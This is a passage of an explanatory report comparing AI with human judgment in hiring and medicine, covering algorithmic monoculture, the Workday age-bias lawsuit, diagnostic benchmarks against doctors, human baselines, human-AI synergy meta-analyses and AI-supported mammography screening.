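Even a model that is fairer and more accurate than recruiters on average could leave some applicants much worse off. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers. At first, each employer has its own recruiter, who wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the recruiters' errors are independent. Then all ten employers switch to one model, which wrongly rejects only 5% but gives each applicant the same answer at every employer.

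| | Ten independent recruiters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 1,000 | 500 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected at least once | 651 | 50 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | almost certainly 0 | 50 |

If ten recruiters each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The shared model makes half as many errors, but it rejects the same applicants each time, so 5% of good applicants are shut out of every job.

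In this example, the shared model does more harm if losing all ten chances is more than 20 times as bad as losing one. It could be, because an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects still has nine others and may hardly suffer. The expected-harm formula can account for this only if its average harm per error reflects how the errors are distributed.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is usually not a serious wrong in itself. If one employer rejects applicants for a silly reason, such as the font on their CV, they can apply elsewhere. But when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, the same reason can exclude applicants from a large part of the job market.

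One suggested remedy is to add some randomness. If each of the ten employers in the example interviewed a random fifth of the people the model rejected, the number of good applicants shut out everywhere would fall from 50 to about 5, since the chance of all ten passing over an applicant is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The employers would also have to interview a fifth of the bad applicants the model rejected.

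In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. Competing firms can make worse hires overall when they all use the same one, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop of identical plants.

An invented example shows how this happens. Two firms each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiters independently identify that candidate 50% of the time. An algorithm identifies the candidate 70% of the time, but when it fails, it ranks them far down the list.

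- If both firms rely on their recruiters, the first finds the candidate half the time, and the second finds the candidate in half of the remaining cases. One of them succeeds 75% of the time.
- If both use the algorithm, the second firm has the same list as the first and gains nothing from looking again. One of them succeeds 70% of the time.

Neither firm would gain by going back to its recruiters on its own. When both use the algorithm, each has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, and a firm that switched back to recruiters would have only a 32.5% chance. If the other firm relied on its recruiters, using the algorithm would help even more. Although each firm's choice is sensible, the two together do worse than when both relied on recruiters.

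The loss in this example is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large the loss could get in one model of a hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. This is more reassuring for employers than for the applicants Creel and Hellman worry about, because a market can fill its jobs well while rejecting the same few good people every time.

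*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) measured how correlated errors are in practice by comparing the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if errors were independent. If two systems each fail 5% of people independently, both should fail the same person 0.25% of the time. If both actually fail the same person 1% of the time, the ratio is 4. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data consistently failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. Ten employers with ten products would therefore probably fall somewhere between the two columns of the table above.

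### Recruiters share prejudices too

Defenders of AI can object that the recruiters in the example are unrealistic, because human errors are also correlated. If all ten recruiters were prejudiced against the same 10% of good applicants, they would shut out 100 people, twice as many as the shared model would.

The evidence partly supports this objection. Although the size of the racial gap varied between companies, Kline and colleagues could not rule out that all 108 favoured white names at least slightly. Small shared biases add up over many applications. If every employer contacted applicants at the average rates and decided independently, applicants with Black names would be about 30% more likely than those with white names to hear nothing from ten employers (7.3% compared with 5.6%).

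But the same data show that prejudice was concentrated in some companies, and that companies differed in their gender preferences. An applicant who meets a prejudiced employer can often find a fairer one, but not if employers share a model. The comparison should therefore use the measured correlation between decisions for both people and models, because assuming that recruiters decide independently makes them look better than they are, and assuming that they all think alike makes the model look better by comparison.

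The argument that a program is easier to correct than a judge also applies to recruiters. OpenAI's models went from a clear preference for white names in 2023 to no measurable gap in 2026, while Kline and colleagues found that the gaps at particular companies persisted over time. Employers that share a model would all get a correction at once, but they would also all get a bad update, so the audits have to continue after deployment.

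New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. But *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which reviews earlier research, notes that vendors' claims to have reduced bias often don't match defensible definitions of fairness. It also cites Ifeoma Ajunwa's warning that companies often market automation as a cure for bias without the means to check that it works.

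### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether a widely used hiring system unlawfully excluded people. *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias* (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley, who is over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself, alleging that its AI tools disadvantage older applicants. The case also includes claims about race, sex and disability.

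In May 2025 the court provisionally let Mobley bring the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. It found that he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", Workday's use of AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The standard at this first step is low, and the court looks more closely after the two sides exchange evidence. In June 2026 the judge also allowed claims under California law to continue.

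More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse permission for the wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the disputed features came from two different companies, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

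The two sides dispute whether applicants faced one shared system or many separate ones. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. If that is right, a long run of rejections is poor evidence that the AI caused them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from the case contain no ages.

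The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 already bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

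## Diagnosis tests that set AI against doctors

A published medical case comes with its diagnosis, so researchers can give the same case to a doctor and an AI system and mark both answers. Comparisons in bail and hiring are harder because some outcomes are missing. Employers, for example, rarely learn whether they rejected the wrong applicant. But nobody keeps records of doctors solving published cases alone, so researchers have to recruit doctors and decide what resources they may use, and those decisions can greatly change the doctors' score.

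Such tests are now influential. In September 2026 a paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* reviewed several hundred studies and argued that AI already surpasses doctors in many respects and may soon care for patients on its own. IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, describes objections from the profession.

### Microsoft's stepwise test

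King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that a Microsoft system called MAI-DxO could diagnose up to 85% of a set of very hard cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test behind this claim. They took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025 to teach doctors. Many earlier tests gave a model all the facts at once. Here the doctor or AI system had to ask for them:

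1. The solver reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. The solver asks questions or orders specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals only what the solver asked for and refuses vague requests.
3. When ready, the solver commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model, the Judge, compares it with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale that doctors wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely the same.

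Microsoft's own doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge about five. In four of those, they thought the Judge had been too strict.

Solvers often ordered tests that the real patient never had. The Gatekeeper makes up plausible results for these tests, because an answer of "not available" would have shown solvers that they were off track. It has access to the final diagnosis when it makes up a result. In a transcript that Nori and colleagues print, the biopsy result supporting the leading diagnosis is made up, whereas a real biopsy can be inconclusive. A panel of doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers and found none that gave the diagnosis away. The human participants used the same Gatekeeper, so the made-up results probably don't favour either side, though they may make the exercise easier than real diagnosis.

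The researchers also counted costs, because a solver who orders every test will find more diseases. They charged $300 for each visit, defined as an unbroken run of questions, and took most test prices from a large American health system's 2023 list.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model, here OpenAI's o3, play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right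 for $795.

| Solver | Correct | Average cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

Most of the accuracy comes from o3 itself. Adding a single panel without a budget raised accuracy by about three percentage points, which is not statistically significant, but cut the cost of diagnosis by 40%. That cost excludes anything that follows a wrong diagnosis, so a solver that gives up early looks cheap.

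### Twenty-one doctors without a search engine

The 21 doctors worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They were tested on the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had set aside while building MAI-DxO. The best doctor got 41% right.

Microsoft told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, because the cases are published online and a search could have turned up the answers. But Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object in *AI vs doctors* that the test took away textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and feedback, "the core resources that define contemporary medical practice". They also think 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

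The complaint about numbers is the weaker of the two. On the same 56 cases, asking for one thing at a time as the doctors did, MAI-DxO got 47 right (83.9%). Allowing for chance, its true rate on cases like these is probably between 72% and 91%. The best doctor scored far below that range, so a larger group of generalists under the same ban would hardly have closed the gap.

The complaint about conditions is much stronger, because recruiting more doctors would not have fixed them. A family doctor with a baffling patient looks things up, asks a colleague and refers the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues themselves call their figure for doctors a first-order approximation, say that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether a whole hospital team would be the better comparison. Human teams can evidently solve cases like these, because the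 answer key consists of diagnoses that doctors published. Hospitals would not necessarily score 100%, though, because the test could only include cases that someone had solved.

A generalist working alone may still be the right baseline for a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, a setting that Nori and colleagues have in mind. Even there, the doctor would usually have a reference book or a phone.

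They also admit that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the test could not measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare, serious disease. An AI system that scored 80% on Microsoft's cases could find 8 of them but also wrongly suspect the disease in 5% of the other patients, raising about 50 false alarms that each lead to more tests and worry.

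### Tests published in 2026

A later version of Microsoft's study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system, MAI-DxO, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual cases. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports accuracy of about 83% for MAI-DxO and about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up.

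So the system scored 2.3 times as high as the doctors, down from four times in the earlier test. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, being able to look things up nearly doubled their score. But the system still led by 47 percentage points, compared with 64 before, so on these figures the ban on outside sources explains only about a quarter of the original gap.

One of the new study's examples shows what the panel adds to a stronger model. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on the nerves and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an old stomach operation and a diet with almost no fruit, tested for vitamin C and found scurvy.

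International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the study used simulations of two sets of cases and no real consultations. According to 凤凰网, Microsoft next plans to let real patients at an American medical centre use the system.

Peter Brodeur and colleagues at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already moved closer to ordinary practice by using the records of real emergency patients. Their *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested a preview of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. The title of the 2024 draft began with the word "Superhuman". According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the researchers graded diagnoses at three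 points between triage, the first quick sorting of patients, and admission to the hospital.

In the early stage, the model's diagnosis was right or very close in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, according to a *Science* news report quoted by Human Progress. ChatAI's *AI Diagnoses Patients More Accurately Than Doctors in Emergency Room Study* (2026) says this part of the work involved two physicians and 76 cases.

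The small sample matters much more here than in Microsoft's test. With 76 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, and the model's lead over the better physician is about nine patients. Two physicians are also too few to show how emergency doctors in general would do.

Smithsonian Magazine notes that the model worked only from written documentation. The two physicians also read records, but a doctor on duty would see whether the patient was pale, confused or in pain. Staff who saw the patient chose what to write down, so we can infer little from the result about an AI system that has to gather the facts itself. The result is good evidence that a model can read a messy hospital record about as well as a physician, and perhaps better.

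Specialists can also score lower than AI in these tests. Brodeur's team and Microsoft used general-purpose models, but *LungDiag* (2025) describes a system built for respiratory diseases, which was tested against nine certified respiratory physicians on 110 randomly chosen records from three medical centres. The system had an F1 score of 0.745, and the best physician 0.541. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false diagnoses. When each could name three possible diseases, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.927 and 0.834. ChatGPT 4.0 did about as well as the physicians, so a hospital in 2025 could have reached quite different conclusions about "AI" depending on which system it tried.

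Some results are less favourable to AI. According to M3 Global Research's summary, a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* found that language models settle on one diagnosis too early when several are possible, and concluded that they are not ready to make clinical decisions alone. Microsoft's panel includes an argumentative member to prevent this kind of early commitment. Brodeur's team and Rao's both want more research, and the proposals include clinical trials.

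### A checklist for human baselines

These problems are common well beyond medicine. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) recommend how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They drew on research about AI testing and on measurement theory, the study of what makes a score meaningful, and turned their advice into a checklist. When they applied the checklist to 115 human baselines, they found that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure reliably how people and AI differ.

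*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the faults that Wei and colleagues documented. Researchers tested small groups or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different test items, and did not report the uncertainty in their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses some of these faults by asking developers to describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the AI's, or to explain why they have no human baseline.

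The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 test make a good worked example:

| What to check | The doctors in the 2025 test | Likely effect on their score |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Generalists from two countries, no specialists | Lower than a hospital's |
| How many | 21 doctors, who made 764 diagnoses | Little, given the size of the gap |
| Pay | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Time | No limit, but a request to finish as many cases as possible | Probably lower |
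| Training | Not mentioned | Unknown |
| Tools | No search engines, language models or other online sources | Lower, perhaps by a lot |
| Same cases | 56 for the doctors, 304 for the main AI results | None, but it affects the AI's score |
| Same format | One request at a time for doctors, several at once for the AI | None found on the AI's accuracy |
| Same marking | Yes, by the Judge | Little |
| Uncertainty | An average and a best score, without a margin of error | None |

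The difference in cases is harmless, though it looks like a serious flaw. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56 cases than on all 304, so the mismatch made Microsoft's lead look smaller. Nori and colleagues deserve credit for reporting enough detail to show this.

Time is a less obvious problem. Each doctor completed 36 cases on average and spent 11.8 minutes on each, or about seven hours in all. People asked to finish as many cases as possible have a reason to guess and move on, especially if nothing depends on the answer. The missing information about pay matters because pay could have weakened this incentive if it rewarded correct diagnoses, or strengthened it if it rewarded completed cases.

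Training matters because the doctors had to type requests to a program, one at a time, instead of examining a patient. A few practice cases would have shown whether their scores rose as they got used to the program.

Several features of Microsoft's test were meant to treat both sides equally, but equal conditions can be far from normal ones. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026) compares an AI agent called MIRA with ten doctors who worked independently under the same conditions. Four were board-certified doctors at a German university hospital, with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other six ranged from one who had just passed the licensing exam to a cancer and blood specialist with 15 years' experience, so few actual doctors would match an average for those six.

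Testing doctors and AI under identical conditions is a sensible way to compare their skill at a set task. But for a deployment decision, the fairer baseline is the current process, including any help that doctors normally have and the AI system can't use.

Even when doctors get generous conditions, the test may not be evenly matched. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025) gave 30 gastroenterologists, each with over ten years' experience, two weeks to complete a questionnaire of up to ten cases. But the doctors received the cases in Chinese and the seven language models received them in English, so a poor translation could have helped one side.

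### More than one human level

Microsoft's two tests alone produced several "human levels". An AI system that solved 38% of such cases would be well above the average doctor without reference material (20%) and just above the average doctor with it (36%), but below the best of the original 21 doctors (41%). A headline writer could call it superhuman or worse than a family doctor, depending on the comparison.

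Romero and colleagues propose to replace the single human level with a set of scales, one for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A level on a scale corresponds to the share of the world's population who would succeed at a task of that difficulty:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

Success becomes B times rarer with each level. If B is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. A model then gets a position on every scale, and it might be far above most people in knowledge but below them in something else.

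To build the scales, Romero and colleagues collected school and reasoning test questions that a known number of people had answered correctly. A language model rated how much of each ability a question requires. The people who took these tests are not typical of the world's population, so language models also estimated how the whole world would have done, accounting for factors like age, schooling and language.

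The researchers then worked out B for each ability and found that it was about 5 for knowledge but 32 for volume, the amount of material a task involves. About one person in 130 would therefore succeed at level 3 on the knowledge scale, compared with one in 33,000 on the volume scale. Assuming a B of 10 for every ability would make the two results seem equally impressive.

The weakest step is the estimate for the whole world. To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. For a set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when assuming that the subgroup was typical.

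For TIMSS, an international school test, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. They correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83, so the language models apparently made the estimate worse for this test. Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to fix this, but nobody has worldwide test results to check the final scales against.

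For medicine, doctors would be a better reference group than the world's population. Almost nobody could solve Microsoft's cases, so on a scale based on everyone, every doctor would be near the top. Microsoft's 764 diagnoses come to about 14 per case, enough to rank the 56 cases roughly by the share of generalists who solved them. If researchers did the same with specialists and with hospital teams, a hospital could see how an AI system performs on the cases its own staff find hard, and whether it fails on easy ones. A system that solves 80% of cases might still miss diagnoses that almost any doctor would make.

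## Doctors and other people working with AI

When a hospital buys a diagnostic AI system, a doctor usually reads its suggestion and then decides, as judges do with risk scores. The outcome depends on what the doctor tells the system, when she believes it, and whether she would have found the answer anyway, none of which is measured by tests that compare AI alone with doctors alone.

Doctors rarely work alone. In many countries, two radiologists read every breast X-ray. When considering an AI system, a hospital usually chooses between its doctors as they work now and the same doctors with the system.

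### Augmentation and synergy

There are two ways to score a person working with AI. Augmentation is the gain over the same person working alone, and synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone:

augmentation = human with AI − human alone

synergy = human with AI − the better of human alone and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. So

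augmentation = 69 − 55 = +14 percentage points

synergy = 69 − 73 = −4 percentage points

The AI helped the people a lot, but it would have done better without them.

The same experimenters also asked people to identify birds in photographs, with an AI that was again right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both +9 points.

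Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The figures fit this. People were right about 69% of the time on the hotel reviews, but they could have matched that by following the AI on a random 78% of reviews and their own judgement on the rest, so the score is no evidence that they knew which predictions to doubt. On the birds, choosing at random between their own answer and the AI's would have given them a score between 73% and 81%. They scored 90%, so they must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews, which means people came much closer to the best possible score on the birds.

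Which measure matters depends on whether a hospital could use AI alone. If the law or caution rules that out, the hospital only needs to know whether its doctors do better with AI than without it, which is augmentation. If AI alone is a real option, negative synergy is a reason to consider it. But a doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a few disastrous errors.

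### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper was the first large meta-analysis of this question, meaning a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI that sort or predict. The current figures come from a follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The two collections of studies hardly overlap, but the results are very similar:

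| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Number of effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

An effect size is the result of one comparison, and a single experiment can supply several. The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

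g = difference between the two average scores ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary, and the full formula adds a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI scored 5.3 points higher on average than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. On the same test, a synergy of −0.35 means that people with AI scored 3.5 points lower on average than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

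The synergy figure is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18, and it comes from only 54 experiments because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the figure shrank to −0.20. The baseline is also slightly too high, because it is the higher of two noisy averages and chance tends to inflate the higher one. The augmentation figure has a different weakness. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results.

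AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers. An auditing agent built on another company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect average, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers' own checks were also small, so the collection may contain errors, but only a lot of errors, all in one direction, would reproduce the 2024 pattern by accident.

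The results behind the averages varied widely. In the 2024 data, synergy was +0.46 in experiments where people were better than the AI alone and −0.54 where the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so where the AI was better, the weaker judge usually had the final say. Synergy was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and +0.19 for creative tasks, such as writing a text. The creative result could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

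In the 2026 data, people and AI did better together when they divided the work. People also gained more when the AI gave explanations, which had made no clear difference in 2024. The experiments being compared differ in many other ways, so these findings are more useful for suggesting new experiments than for deciding how a hospital should use AI.

Negative synergy doesn't prove that people should leave the work to AI, though it is sometimes taken as proof. The formula uses whichever performed better in testing, the person or the AI, and a hospital that hasn't tested both on its own patients doesn't know which one that is. The average is also a poor forecast for any particular workplace, because nearly all the variation between the experiments reflects real differences rather than chance.

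### Doctors with GPT-4

The most discussed medical example is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them.

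For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final choice, and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked the whole answer. These are the median scores:

- doctors with their normal resources: 74%;
- doctors with GPT-4 as well: 76%;
- GPT-4 alone: 92%.

Augmentation was therefore about 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, and synergy was about −16. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from October 2026, points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

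The model's score is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only three attempts at the six cases. A researcher also entered a prompt that the team had refined over several rounds, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask. Fourteen of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot at most once before. The trial therefore compares expert prompters with beginners, as well as a model working alone with a model used by a doctor. It is quite a good measure of what happens when a hospital gives doctors a chatbot without training, as many did, but it doesn't show well what doctors could achieve with AI.

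The doctors may have asked poor questions, clung to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. Later work suggests that the task and the design of the tool both matter. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored more than six points higher than those without it on questions about treating and managing patients. Such questions often have no single right answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a doctor. Doctors who used it did better than doctors with conventional resources, though still no better than the model alone.

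### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026), a position statement from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that clinicians who consider an AI system infallible may overlook its mistakes. Better AI can make this bias worse, because checking feels less worthwhile.

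The economist Susan Athey and colleagues worked out the consequences in a theoretical model, which Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes. In some cases, an organisation gets worse results from a better AI system because its staff put in less effort. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and a doctor catches half of its mistakes without adding any of her own. Together they are right 95% of the time. A new version is right in 94% of cases, but the doctor relaxes and catches only a tenth of the mistakes:

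94 + 0.1 × 6 = 94.6%

The AI has improved by four points, but the patients are slightly worse off. A hospital that tested only the AI would see just the improvement.

People can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's estimates, though informative, did not consistently do so.

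Agarwal and colleagues compared each radiologist's answers with what the evidence justified. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own reading. The radiologists also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If it noticed something new, the odds should rise to 16 to 9, or 64%, but if it only noticed the same shadow, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who can't tell which of these happened may be overconfident when the AI agrees with her.

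Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. Dividing the work was also associated with better results in the 2026 meta-analysis. It requires a good rule for assigning cases, and someone has to test that rule on new patients.

### The public with chatbots

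Patients are in a harder position than doctors because they may not know which symptoms matter. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

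The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the people without a chatbot.

Much of it was lost in the conversations between users and chatbots. Users often left out important details, and the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Many users then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A model that asked better questions might draw out the missing details, and one that answered more clearly might help users recognize the relevant condition.

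The experiment used models from 2024 and participants who were acting out a scenario. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Newer models may well do much better with the public, but a company can't establish that by reporting a higher score on written cases, since the models in this experiment already scored nearly perfectly on them.

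### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by comparing the whole process with AI to the whole process without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this with nearly 106,000 women. Half of them had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). For the other half, an AI system first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one, with suspicious areas marked by the AI.

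The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the screening itself found nothing. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts, from which one can work out the share of cancers that screening detected:

with AI: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

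two radiologists: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The miss rate, the share of real problems that a checker fails to flag, therefore fell from 26.2% to 19.5%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* is a good example of a fair comparison. This Danish study of 257,671 mammograms used the existing process of two radiologists as its human baseline, which is harder to beat than one radiologist. The first radiologist alone detected 63.7% of cancers, and the full process detected 73.9%. An AI system that detected 69% would beat the first radiologist but still make Danish screening worse if it replaced the whole process.

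The Swedish result also reflects how the radiologists used the AI's advice, including any cancers they missed because they trusted it too much or ignored it. The two years of follow-up reduce the problem of selective labels, because a cancer that screening missed can still be diagnosed in that time.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance. Because the two groups were alike at the start, most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early is a benefit, but others might never have harmed anyone, and treating those does harm. If the AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the next round of screening should find fewer in that group.

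The interval cancers are the best evidence so far that the new process is safe. There were 12% fewer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the process passed. It also left the radiologists with far less work. The trial took place in one country with one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists.

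### When using AI changes the doctors

All these comparisons treat human performance as fixed, but doctors who use AI every day may work differently when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others.

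The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. These are the shares of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma:

- before the AI arrived: 28.4%;
- after it arrived, on days when it was off: 22.4%;
- after it arrived, on days when it was on: 25.3%.

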